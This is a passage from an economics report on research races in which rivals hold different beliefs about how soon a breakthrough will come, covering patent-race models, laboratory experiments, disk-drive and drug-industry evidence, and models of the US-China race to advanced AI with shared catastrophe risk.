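For example, suppose that firms start with even odds that the breakthrough is possible, that λ is 0.5 if it is, that V = 1, and that nobody discounts the future. Each firm starts at an effort of 0.167 in a two-firm race and 0.2 in a three-firm race. After three years without success, effort per firm is about 0.13 in both races. After ten years, it is 0.080 with two firms and 0.063 with three.

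Hussain's example is cold fusion. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced fusion energy at room temperature. A burst of research followed, most attempts to repeat the experiment failed, and the field shrank to a small, steady core. Hussain's model produces such a core, but partly because its firms discount their costs and not the prize, which makes research seem cheaper and cheaper as the years pass. A more direct explanation is that some scientists, such as Peter Hagelstein at MIT, went on believing in the effect after most others had stopped. A model needs different priors to describe that.

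A firm that stops spending may still believe the breakthrough is possible. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies investors who take turns trying for an innovation when results arrive only after a delay. If the delay is long, investment stops and starts again. During a pause, investors stay out because an earlier investor may already have succeeded without knowing it. As the earlier results come in, that risk falls, and a later investor goes ahead despite being more pessimistic than those who held back. Without the delay, investment stays constant until the shared belief falls to a threshold, and then stops for good.

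### When a rival succeeds at the first step

In the two-step race with fixed beliefs, a rival's first success was only bad news. Choi (1991) pointed out in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* that it is also good news if nobody knows how hard the problem is, because the laggard, though now behind, learns that the project may be easier than it feared.

Either effect can be stronger. Suppose, for example, that the players in the two-step race share an estimate of λ, which doubles when one of them completes the first step and doesn't change again. If the estimate starts at 0.1, the race is worth 0.5% of the prize to each player before the first step is completed and 0.6% to the laggard afterwards. If it starts at 0.5, the value falls from 18% of the prize to 7%. At the lower estimate, the long expected wait had removed most of the race's value, so evidence of a shorter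 wait outweighs the lost position, while at the higher estimate falling behind matters more. The laggard works harder than before in both cases, by 43% in the first and 27% in the second.

Because success by one firm informs the other, each may prefer to let its rival go first. A firm that has given up may also come back. Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, let firms stop and restart, and find that a firm that has fallen behind returns only if the prize is large enough. A prize just below that threshold can make firms persist longer at the first step than one just above it, because whoever completes the first step will then have the second to itself.

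Dosis and Muthoo use superconductivity as an example. After the 1986 discovery at IBM's Zurich laboratory, physicists realized that other materials might also conduct without resistance at high temperatures, and hundreds joined the search.

A firm can learn from a rival's success only if it hears about it. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models a race in which a firm that completes the first stage can either publish the solution for a reward, which lets the other firm start on the second stage too, or keep quiet and work on the second stage alone. The firm publishes if it succeeds early but keeps quiet if it succeeds late, because by then its rival is close to giving up and good news would keep it in the race. Choi's encouraging effect therefore disappears when the lagging firm is most discouraged.

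Song and Zhao also find that two competing firms can be less likely to finish the project than one firm working alone. This happens when the first stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, because both firms fear they have already fallen behind and so quit too soon.

### When a rival gives up

Firms in Moscarini and Squintani's race learn about each other's private evidence only from who stays and who leaves. When a rival leaves, a survivor that was close to leaving always learns bad news and quits at once. Moscarini and Squintani call this the *survivor's curse*.

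To put numbers on their gamma example, suppose that two firms both start with a = 1 and b = 2. Each also has private evidence equivalent to seeing one equally hard problem solved after three units of effort. Each firm does one unit of research a year at a yearly cost of 20% of the prize, so staying in the race is worthwhile as long as its estimate of λ is above 0.2.

If the firms pooled their evidence, both would quit after 3.5 years without success. With private evidence, each is encouraged by the other's persistence and plans to stay for 4.35 years, about ten months too long. If one leaves just before then, the other lowers its estimate from 0.20 to 0.18 and leaves immediately.

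A firm may also make the opposite mistake. Discouraged by its own evidence, it quits early, then sees its rival carry on and realizes too late that the rival had better news. Private evidence can therefore lengthen or shorten the total time spent on research. In a 2007 draft, Moscarini and Squintani conclude that a sufficiently impatient planner would want more research than the firms do, because pessimistic firms leave too soon.

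The curse provides a test for whether firms have private evidence. If all evidence were public, firms with different costs would almost always quit at different times, with the more efficient one staying longer. Near-simultaneous exits by firms with clearly different costs therefore suggest that they were learning from each other's behaviour. Awaya and Krishna mention a possible example. Sony and a joint venture of Canon and Toshiba were the main competitors to develop a new kind of television screen. Sony publicly abandoned the technology in 2009, and other firms soon did the same.

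### Why the firm that knows less can win

Awaya and Krishna study a race in which one firm has better private evidence than the other. An established firm and a startup compete for a patent that may be impossible to win. If the innovation is feasible, each active firm succeeds at the same rate, λ; otherwise, neither can succeed. Each firm pays a running cost while it is active. Quitting is permanent, and the other firm sees it immediately.

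Before the race, an established firm and a startup each privately receive a signal, good or bad, about whether the innovation is feasible. The established firm's signal is more often correct, but the firms are otherwise identical. Without a rival, the established firm would be at least as likely to succeed as the startup.

Suppose the innovation has a 50% chance of being feasible, λ is 0.5 a year, and the running cost is 5% of the prize a year. The established firm's signal is right 80% of the time and the startup's 60%. A firm should quit when its belief that the innovation is feasible falls to 10%. Awaya and Krishna's formulas give these exit times if nobody succeeds.

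| Established firm's signal | Startup's signal | Established firm quits | Startup quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0.81 years | 0.81 years |
| Bad | Good | 0.81 years | 1.62 years |
| Good | Bad | 3.18 years | 3.18 years |
| Good | Good | 3.99 years | 3.99 years |

The firms have equal chances in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the established firm has bad news and leaves, while the startup has good news and carries on alone. If the innovation is feasible, the startup therefore wins 46% of the time and the established firm 44%. The difference is small in this example because the fourth case is uncommon.

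The established firm could avoid this by waiting to learn the startup's signal, but the wait is too long to be worthwhile. A startup with bad news leaves only after 3.18 years, so the established firm would have to stay until then to find out. Even if the startup's signal turned out to be good, an established firm with bad news should have left after 1.22 years. The startup is in a much better position because it learns the established firm's more reliable signal by staying for 0.81 years, which it would want to do anyway.

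If firms could not see each other leave, the startup could learn nothing from its rival and would lose its advantage. Awaya and Krishna prove that the better-informed firm then earns more. With the numbers above, each firm would win 47% of the time if the innovation is feasible, but the established firm would waste less money if it is infeasible.

Even so, in the race with visible exits, each firm's expected profit rises with the quality of its own signal, and Awaya and Krishna show that the established firm would be worse off if it replaced its experienced researchers with novices. The established firm's problem is that its rival can infer what it knows from its decisions.

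The startup continues because it has weighed its own good signal against the established firm's bad one and found that a little more research is worth the cost. Its persistence therefore does not prove that it is overconfident. The race produces the innovation more often than a joint plan would. If both signals were bad, firms that shared them would stop after 0.41 years instead of 0.81.

### Should progress be public?

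An organizer who wants a breakthrough has to decide how much to tell contestants about each other. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, describe the same trade-off as Choi. News of a competitor's progress reduces doubt about whether the project is feasible, but it can also discourage those who have fallen behind. More surprisingly, Halac, Kartik and Liu find in *Contests for Experimentation* that hiding successes and sharing the prize often works better than announcing any success at once and giving the winner everything. Contestants who don't hear about others' failures have less reason to become discouraged.

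Keeping estimates of the prize's value private can also increase effort. In *Fighting for Lemons*, rivals compete over several battles for a prize whose value is uncertain but the same for everyone. Losing a battle suggests that the other side has a high estimate of that value, which partly makes up for falling behind. Overall incentives to compete are therefore stronger when estimates are private than when they are public.

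### Is a rival's effort evidence?

All these models of private evidence assume a common prior, so a player learns from its rival's choices as well as from failed research. When the players' priors differ, each learns only from failed research.

The two assumptions give opposite predictions about what a firm does when its rival quits. Suppose one firm in the survivor's curse example quits after one year. If the remaining firm thinks its rival acted on evidence, its estimate of λ falls from 0.33 to just under 0.20, and it leaves at once. If it thinks the rival was pessimistic from the start, its estimate does not change. It would have left after 2.5 years if both firms had kept trying without success. With only one firm trying, the bad news builds up half as fast, so the firm stays until year four.

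The effect on the race's intensity is just as large. In the pay-as-you-go race, a believer and a sceptic with fixed views have a combined effort of 0.382. If the sceptic instead took the believer's spending as proof that λ is 0.5, the total would rise to 0.719. Disagreement therefore calms the race only if the sceptic doesn't change its view in response to its rival's spending.

If spending can persuade the sceptic, the believer has a reason to hide its spending. In Awaya and Krishna's race, an established firm with bad news could not scare off the startup by bluffing and staying on, because the startup would conclude that the news was good and stay longer.

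But private evidence poorly explains open disagreement that lasts for years. In the numerical version of Awaya and Krishna's race, any two firms still competing after 3.2 years know each other's signals and hold the same belief. Different priors can keep rivals disagreeing for much longer, as the gamma example shows, even though both sides see every failure.

Real rivals may differ in both their evidence and their priors. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) combines the two in a different setting, where many people decide whether to attack a currency peg or some other status quo. Each person has a private signal and their own prior, and everyone knows how the priors are distributed. In a research race with both differences, a sceptic would have to judge how much of the believer's spending reflected evidence rather than its prior, and raise its own estimate only for the part it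 attributed to evidence.

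## Do people and firms race as the models say?

In laboratory races, people usually work hardest when they are level with their rival and ease off when they fall behind, as many models with shared beliefs predict. But players who are only slightly behind often keep chasing when the theory predicts they will give up. The evidence from firms is more mixed. Laggards innovated more than leaders in the disk drive industry, while drug companies that fell behind sped up in some markets and slowed in others. A brief search found no experiment or field study that gave rivals different beliefs about the arrival rate, so the predictions about believers and sceptics are still untested.

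### A race with assigned leaders and followers

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 two-player races among 94 people in a Montreal laboratory. The first player to collect 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20, and players who tied shared it. In each round, a player could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8. If both bought something, each also received a free point, which represented learning from the rival's research.

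Some pairs started level, while in others one player had a head start of two or four points. Half of the races began eight points closer to the finish. Everyone played ten races against randomly chosen opponents and took turns as leader and follower.

The game is a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' race in which players learn of each other's progress after a delay. In its equilibrium, players who are tied each buy two points a round, and a player who is two or more points behind gives up.

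In the longer races, players bought an average of 1.65 points a round when level, 1.47 when ahead and 0.84 when behind. In the shorter races, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

The ranking fits the theory, but followers gave up more slowly than it predicts. The next table shows what players did at moderate gaps, where in equilibrium every follower buys nothing and every leader buys one point.

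| Gap | Followers buying 0, 1 and 2 points | Leaders buying 0, 1 and 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21%, 18%, 61% | 3%, 24%, 73% |
| 3 points | 33%, 21%, 47% | 3%, 53%, 44% |
| 4 points | 53%, 16%, 31% | 4%, 45%, 51% |

Followers who were five or more points behind did give up, in 94% of their decisions on average.

In the longer races, chasing cost pairs who started two points apart 20% of what they could have earned together. In equilibrium they would have lost nothing. Pairs who started level lost 27%, less than the predicted 38%, probably because one player often got ahead and competition then eased. Players came closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session, so some of the chasing came from inexperience.

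Each purchase in this race added a known number of points, so a follower had no chance of a lucky breakthrough and the players had no reason to disagree about how hard the problem was.

### Earlier laboratory races

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers' model of a race with random progress, which predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the finish, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as the race progressed. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory limited support.

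A few years later, Silipo let players choose between cooperating and competing. As Kassab and Xie recount, pairs who started level were more likely to cooperate than pairs who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

Breitmoser and colleagues ran an experiment on races that offer a series of prizes and have no fixed end. In theory, a small change in the conditions can decide whether two firms keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader. The participants reacted to such changes much less than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the experiment one player tended to gain a lasting lead.

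A model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes fitted this behaviour well. Breitmoser and colleagues found that it also explained why investment was highest when rivals were close, largely without assuming that players wanted to beat each other.

### An AI race with a random end

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants acted as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 more immediately. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100, so this was a clock race in which both players knew the rate.

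Depending on the treatment, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The chance was proportionally lower for players who had chosen Unsafe less often.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and they found no difference in how often people chose Unsafe. They looked at position only afterwards, in an exploratory analysis.

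When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. The estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice.

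After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern reverses, and the coefficients imply that each step of lead raises the odds of another Unsafe choice by about 19% if the rival has just played Safe and 23% if the rival has just played Unsafe. In a simpler model that does not separate these histories, leaders choose Unsafe slightly more often than laggards, but the difference is not significant at the usual level. The rival's last choice has a much larger effect in that model, with an Unsafe move more than doubling the odds that the player chooses Unsafe.

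The paper's title therefore fits only some of its results, and even those have another explanation. Only players who won or tied risked the setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe without that risk, just to collect an extra 1.4 per round.

### Disk drives

Outside the laboratory, economists must work out who is racing and who is ahead. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, chose disk drives because the industry seemed especially suited to detecting races. He compared the storage density of each firm's drives with the highest in the industry from 1971 to 1988 and found that firms behind the leader innovated more. The pattern was weaker when many firms were entering or when manufacturers made drives for their own use.

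The disk drive race was not winner-take-all. Schroth and Szalay (2010) point out in *Cash Breeds Success* that any firm that innovated earned a reward, even if it was not first.

Leaders also had existing products to protect. Igami (2013) studied disk drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 and found that established firms innovated later than new entrants, despite a substantial cost advantage and strong reasons to move first. Cannibalization, the sales a firm's new product takes from its old one, accounted for at least 51% of the delay.

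An outsider could easily mistake a leader that profits from an existing product for a sceptic. In an illustration not taken from the literature, two firms run the one-step pay-as-you-go race with V = 1 and r = 0.05, and both think λ is 0.5. One of them already sells a product that earns 15.3% of the prize's value a year until either firm succeeds. That firm exerts an effort of about 0.09 and its rival about 0.29, almost exactly as a sceptic and a believer would.

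The two cases differ in how the less active firm responds when its rival works harder. An extra unit of effort from the rival would raise the established firm's effort by about 0.84 units, because its existing profits would end sooner. The same increase would raise the sceptic's effort by only 0.006 units. The disk drive studies show that laggards can out-innovate leaders, but they do not test for this difference.

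### Drug companies

Patents protect drugs unusually well, so the pharmaceutical industry should be a good place to find races. *Racing to Invest*, by Cockburn and Henderson, uses internal data on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies. If the companies were matching each other's spending, their investments should have moved together, but the correlation was weak once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for events that affected every company. Companies were also more productive when their rivals' research went well, which suggests that they learned from one another.

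Cockburn and Henderson caution that this does not rule out strategic behaviour, because theories of racing allow many patterns. In the pay-as-you-go model, for instance, rivals who think a problem is very hard barely react to each other.

Schroth and Szalay identified races from their winners. They took American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999 and treated all the patents that a firm filed in the same week, and received in the same week, as the prize of one race. The records show only the winners, so they inferred the other contestants from which firms owned the earlier technology and which had won similar patents before.

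A firm was more likely to win if it had more cash, and less likely if its rivals had more. Differences in cash can therefore hide differences in belief, since a believer short of cash may invest no more than a well-funded sceptic. The method is less useful for testing discouragement, because it assumes that firms with little chance of winning drop out.

Schroth and Szalay also cite a study of British drug companies by Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen, which found that leading firms innovate more often, the opposite of Lerner's result for disk drives.

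The most detailed evidence on laggards comes from Garfinkel and Hammoudeh's *Competition and Innovation Revisited*. Since 2012, the FDA, the American drug regulator, has given a "breakthrough therapy" designation to early-stage treatments that appear much better than existing ones. When one drug receives the designation, competing projects for the same disease are suddenly behind. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh followed 12,038 projects in phase II, the first trials of whether a drug works in patients, and estimated the rate at which those still in phase II moved on to phase III.

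A rival's designation made the projects left behind about 50% more likely to advance in diseases with relatively few competing projects, but 23% less likely in more crowded fields. This agrees with the model in *Competition and Innovation*, by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, in which competition discourages laggards. Catching up is worth less in a crowded market because other firms will compete away much of the profit. In a 2018 laboratory experiment that Kassab and Xie describe, stronger competition likewise reduced research by laggards and increased it among firms that were level.

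Lagging projects that shared a biological mechanism with the designated drug became more likely to advance, even in crowded fields. One reason may be that they had less far to go to reach the new frontier. But the designation was also good news about their mechanism, and in Choi's model such news can encourage a laggard.

Despite these reactions, Garfinkel and Hammoudeh found no clear change in the rivals' overall research spending, partly because some firms that slowed one project started others elsewhere. They also say the designations do not fit neatly into a patent race. A drug patent usually covers something narrow, such as an active ingredient, so several firms can sell different patented drugs for the same disease.

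### How to test the effect of disagreement

The breakthrough designations come closest to a field test of beliefs, but they change both the rivals' positions and their views of the technology. A cleaner test would need a record of each firm's forecast and an event that changed one firm's forecast without changing its position, its cash or the value of its existing products.

Experimenters could create the disagreement directly in a laboratory. Two players choose their efforts, and a computer then simulates the race twice. Each unit of either player's effort has a hazard of 0.5 in the believer's version and 0.1 in the sceptic's. Both players know the two rates, and each earns only what it wins in its own version. Neither has any reason to learn from the other's effort, as the assumption of different priors requires. A fixed chance that the prize disappears can represent discounting.

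This design would test how people respond to a rival with a different belief, but not whether they would keep their own belief after learning that a rival disagrees. To test that, an experimenter could ask players to forecast how often attempts at an unfamiliar puzzle will succeed, then show each player the rival's forecast. Optimists may differ from pessimists in other ways, so the best comparison would be how hard the same person works against an optimist and against a pessimist.

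Some predictions would be much easier to test than others. In Kassab and Xie's longer races, the middle half of the players averaged between 0.85 and 1.46 points a round. With that much variation, an experiment would need roughly 60 believers facing each type of rival to have a good chance of detecting the predicted 20% drop in their effort against a sceptic. It would need more than 6,000 sceptics per group to detect the predicted rise of less than 2% in sceptics' effort against a believer. If players paid up front, about 40 sceptics per group should be enough, because they should then cut their payments by a quarter.

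Testing the predictions about gaps takes even fewer observations. In the two-step race, a sceptic who is one step ahead of a believer should win about 53% of the time, while a believer with the same lead over another believer should win 84% of the time. About 35 races of each kind would usually be enough to tell these two rates apart.

The prediction most likely to fail is that a sceptic who falls behind a believer will almost stop working. In Kassab and Xie's races, 79% of the followers who were two points behind were still investing, although in equilibrium they would have invested nothing. If sceptics who fall behind are as persistent, a leading believer's chance of winning will be lower than the 99% in the worked race.

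## What do models of the AI race assume about timing, and do the AI rivals agree?

Recent models of the AI race explain why rivals might go too fast despite a shared danger, but they generally assume that all sides agree on when advanced AI will arrive. The real rivals probably disagree. The heads of American laboratories treat very powerful AI as urgent, while China's official plans put more weight on spreading AI through the economy. This is only weak evidence of when each side expects advanced AI, and opinions differ within each country. The earlier results imply a wider gap between the rivals if the leader expects the breakthrough sooner than the laggard does, and a narrower gap if the laggard expects it sooner. Fast copying makes both effects much smaller.

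### How four models treat arrival

AI race models can contain two hazards, one of a breakthrough and one of a disaster that ruins everyone. A player usually works harder if it raises its estimate of the breakthrough hazard, but usually has a reason to slow down if it raises its estimate of the disaster hazard.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety spending makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the industry's resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it comes.

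Above a critical market size, the firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so if others are racing, it may as well try to win. The firms choose once and for all, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, so they cannot respond to news about a rival.

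*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories as they progress from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. When they race, each spends 50%, the transition takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

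The prize for arriving early accounts for most of this difference in speed. Under the common rule, one more month of delay is worth accepting if it lowers the total disaster hazard over the whole journey by 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory accepts the month only if it lowers the total by

3 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.075 ≈ 0.083

The first term triples the discount rate because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The second term reflects the prize, which makes up half of what the industry stands to gain. Each laboratory has two rivals, and a month's head start raises its odds of beating a given rival by about 8%.

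Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose the 50% share.

Arrival is deterministic in Gan's model, so a laboratory can calculate its arrival date from its research share. The date responds only weakly to that share because it also depends partly on growth in computing power, which the laboratories don't control. If the share falls from 50% to 25%, arrival moves from 18 months to 22.1. In the effort-driven races of earlier sections, halving everyone's effort would double the average wait.

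Tan studies the last stage of the race, when each side must decide whether to deploy AGI. A side wants to go first once AGI is worth more than

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

where I is the cost of deployment, S is the share of the value that goes to the loser, and π is the chance that the AGI is safe. The damage from a catastrophe, D, does not appear, because both sides would suffer it whoever deployed. But deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than

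(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these thresholds, where a side deploys at an expected loss, the "suicide region". For example, suppose I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.8. The first threshold is then 1.25, however bad the catastrophe would be. The second is 3.75 if D is 10 and 26.25 if D is 100.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no breakthrough. Two firms improve their technology at a fixed speed, and each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Continued development exposes both firms to a disaster that would end all profits. Each firm chooses only when to stop, and cannot restart.

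If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress, both stop in finite time. If they are slow to notice, neither may want to stop first, because its rival would pull ahead before noticing. In one numerical example, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium when a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped.

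| Model | How advanced AI arrives | What the rivals believe | What drives speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Sooner on average if firms spend more on speed | The abstract mentions no differing forecasts | Number of firms and their resources |
| Gan | On a predictable date that depends on research and computing power | The same effort leads to the same date | A prize that favours early arrival |
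| Tan | A side deploys when AGI is valuable enough | They may differ about whose AGI is safer | Fear of coming second |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Steady progress, with no breakthrough | Each may doubt that the other will ever stop | Profit from being ahead, and slow news of a rival's stop |

In the last three models, as in the RAND model, the rivals cannot disagree about when AGI will arrive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes uncertainty about whether and when superintelligence is possible, but both states face the same uncertainty. Greater certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages them to race.

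In Tan's model, a disagreement about timing would not change when either side deploys. Each side waits for AGI's value to reach a threshold, which does not depend on how fast that value is likely to grow. Two sides with different growth forecasts would therefore wait for the same value but expect to reach it on different dates.

Such a disagreement would matter in Gan's model. Gan also solves a version in which the journey takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18. At the 50% research share, a month's delay then lowers the total disaster hazard by 0.104, more than the 0.083 a racing laboratory needs for delay to be worthwhile. A laboratory that expected the slower journey but faced the original contest for the prize would therefore gain by cutting its research a little. The side that expects a longer wait also does less in the earlier races.

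### Why a shared danger restrains sceptics more

Tan finds that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on the race, but this result assumes that if one side doesn't deploy now, its rival will. If the rival's success may be years away, holding back delays the catastrophe. A sceptic, who thinks the breakthrough is further off, expects a longer delay than a believer does.

An extension of the pay-as-you-go race, made for this report, shows how much this matters. Suppose that whoever makes the breakthrough has an 80% chance of winning a prize of 1 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each player K. Both players agree on those odds. As before, r is 0.05, the believer thinks λ is 0.5 and the sceptic thinks it is 0.1. The best response becomes

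x_i = √(A² + 1.6λx_j + (1.6 − 0.4K)r) − A

where A is x_j + r/λ. A larger K reduces the last term under the root by the same amount for both players. But the believer has a much larger middle term to offset it, because it thinks its rival's effort is likely to succeed. The next table gives the racing intensity.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each player, K | Two believers | Believer and sceptic | Two sceptics |
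|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.583 | 0.315 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.217 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.400 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

When K rises from 0 to 2, two believers cut their effort by 13% and two sceptics cut theirs by 45%. Believers cut less because they think a racing rival will soon bring on the catastrophe anyway, so holding back gains little time, whereas sceptics think it gains decades.

At K = 4, winning is worth nothing on average. Two believers may still race, with an effort of 0.2 each, because each expects to lose 0.40 if both race but 0.53 if it alone stops. They could also both stop, and neither would then want to restart. Fudenberg and Koh describe this kind of coordination problem. If one of the two is a sceptic, the only equilibrium is for both to stop, because the sceptic would put in too little effort to give the believer a reason to race.

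The calculation assumes that the odds of catastrophe do not depend on when AGI arrives. But someone who thinks AGI is near may also think it more dangerous, because less time remains for safety research. This would give them another reason to want everyone to halt, though not a reason to stop alone.

### What the rivals say about timing

The heads of the leading American laboratories have said in similar terms that they want a halt but do not want to stop alone. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, he replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch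 up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

These statements are consistent with a belief that very powerful AI is close, but they are not forecasts. Someone who expected AGI in twenty years could also support a slower pace because of the risks of current models.

Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026) that Chinese developers less often discuss AGI as a turning point in history. He names two exceptions: DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that Wu has announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

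Some Chinese researchers also want to reach AGI by another route. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes work on AI that improves itself by acting in the physical world, based on a different theory of how intelligence works. A researcher with this view might assign a low λ to the American approach and a high λ to the Chinese one, and so could be a sceptic about the American method but still a believer in the breakthrough.

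China's government has started to mention AGI, but does not give it a prominent place. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to use the term. The mention does not show when officials expect AGI to arrive. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says the government is betting mainly on wide adoption of AI, and proposes judging that bet by whether productivity rises.

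The American government's language has moved closer to that of the AI laboratories. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025) described the Trump administration as more sceptical about AGI and superintelligence than many others in Washington, and more concerned with keeping American technology dominant worldwide. A year later, the White House agreed a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI developers and chipmakers. As Gan explains, the accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

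Analysts disagree about whether China is racing to AGI at all. The 2025 article in The Wire China calls the idea of an escalating US-China race misleading and argues that American companies are the ones racing. A later Wire China article replies that the models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 prove Chinese laboratories are working at the frontier. It attributes the opposite view to people who take Beijing's focus on economic uses as a sign that China does not believe in AGI.

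Both articles could be right, because a government and its companies can want different things. A strong model also doesn't show when its makers expect AGI. A laboratory could build an excellent model to sell next year while thinking AGI is decades away.

A rival may also stay out of the race to AGI because it thinks the first to build it will gain little, even if it expects AGI soon. Such a rival has a low V rather than a low λ. American Affairs suggests that China's emphasis on open models and wide adoption may be a sincere strategy rather than a way of settling for second best. In the one-step race, either a low V or a low λ leads a player to exert little effort, so outsiders could easily mistake one for the other.

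### What spending can reveal

American spending is easier to document than American forecasts. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. These companies may expect AGI soon, but they could justify much of this investment without expecting any breakthrough, because data centres also earn money from today's models and demand for AI services is already growing faster than supply.

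Low spending is even weaker evidence of doubt when a company cannot buy what it wants. Chinese laboratories still want more advanced chips than they can get, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's largest AI conference. They also lose engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips.

The pay-as-you-go race shows how misleading this could be. In the standard example, a sceptic exerts an effort of 0.094 against a believer's 0.287. If the weaker player were also a believer, but any given level of research cost it 4.7 times as much as it cost its rival, both would choose the same efforts as before. An observer who counted the chips in use could not tell a sceptical rival from one that cannot get supplies.

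Evidence that AGI was near would make the sceptic work much harder, but it would only confirm what the believer constrained by chip supply already thought. Cheaper chips would lead both to do more research, so a rise in Chinese research after export controls were eased would not prove that Chinese laboratories had believed all along that AGI was near.

### If the leader is the believer

American developers have been ahead by about seven months on average. Most of the public statements suggest that they also expect AGI sooner than their Chinese rivals do. If so, their position resembles that of a believer one step ahead of a sceptic in the earlier two-step race. The believer nearly always wins that race, because the sceptic hardly tries to catch up.

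If the laggard came to believe, like the leader, that AGI is near, total effort in the two-step race would rise by about 60%, from 0.239 to 0.386, and the leader's chance of winning would fall from 99% to 84%. A leader that wants to keep its lead should therefore not try to persuade its rival that AGI is near.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that if both governments believed in AGI enough to take the safety risk seriously, they would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake. He concluded that any arms control agreement would be very unstable if the race was close. His argument is a problem for anyone who hopes that both governments will agree to slow down once they take AGI seriously.

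The example with a shared catastrophe partly supports his worry. With K = 4, converting the sceptic makes a dangerous race possible where there would have been none. But in that example, two believers who could trust each other to stop would have no reason to break the agreement, because winning would be worth nothing. Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if the prize is large enough to outweigh the danger, or if a side believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's.

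### If the laggard is the believer

The opposite case, in which a believer trails a sceptic, is less likely for the laboratories but possible for particular players. Liang or Wu may expect AGI sooner than some of the American companies or officials who are ahead of them. In the two-step race, the trailing believer works about 65% harder than the leader, whose one-step lead gives it only a 53% chance of winning.

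A sceptical leader is also willing to sell its lead. In the earlier licensing example, the sceptic would accept a small fraction of what the believer would pay. By the same reasoning, a government that doubted AGI and wanted the world to use American technology would have little reason to refuse to sell chips or models to a rival, because the income would be immediate and any harm would seem remote.

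American laboratories that think AGI is near widen the country's lead through their research. At the same time, officials who think it is far off might narrow that lead through the exports they allow.

### When a country is not a single player

The two-player model treats each country as a single decision-maker. But American laboratories compete with one another, and their leaders seem to agree that very powerful AI is an urgent concern. Their contest is therefore closer to a race between two rivals who both expect the breakthrough soon, which is the most intense kind.

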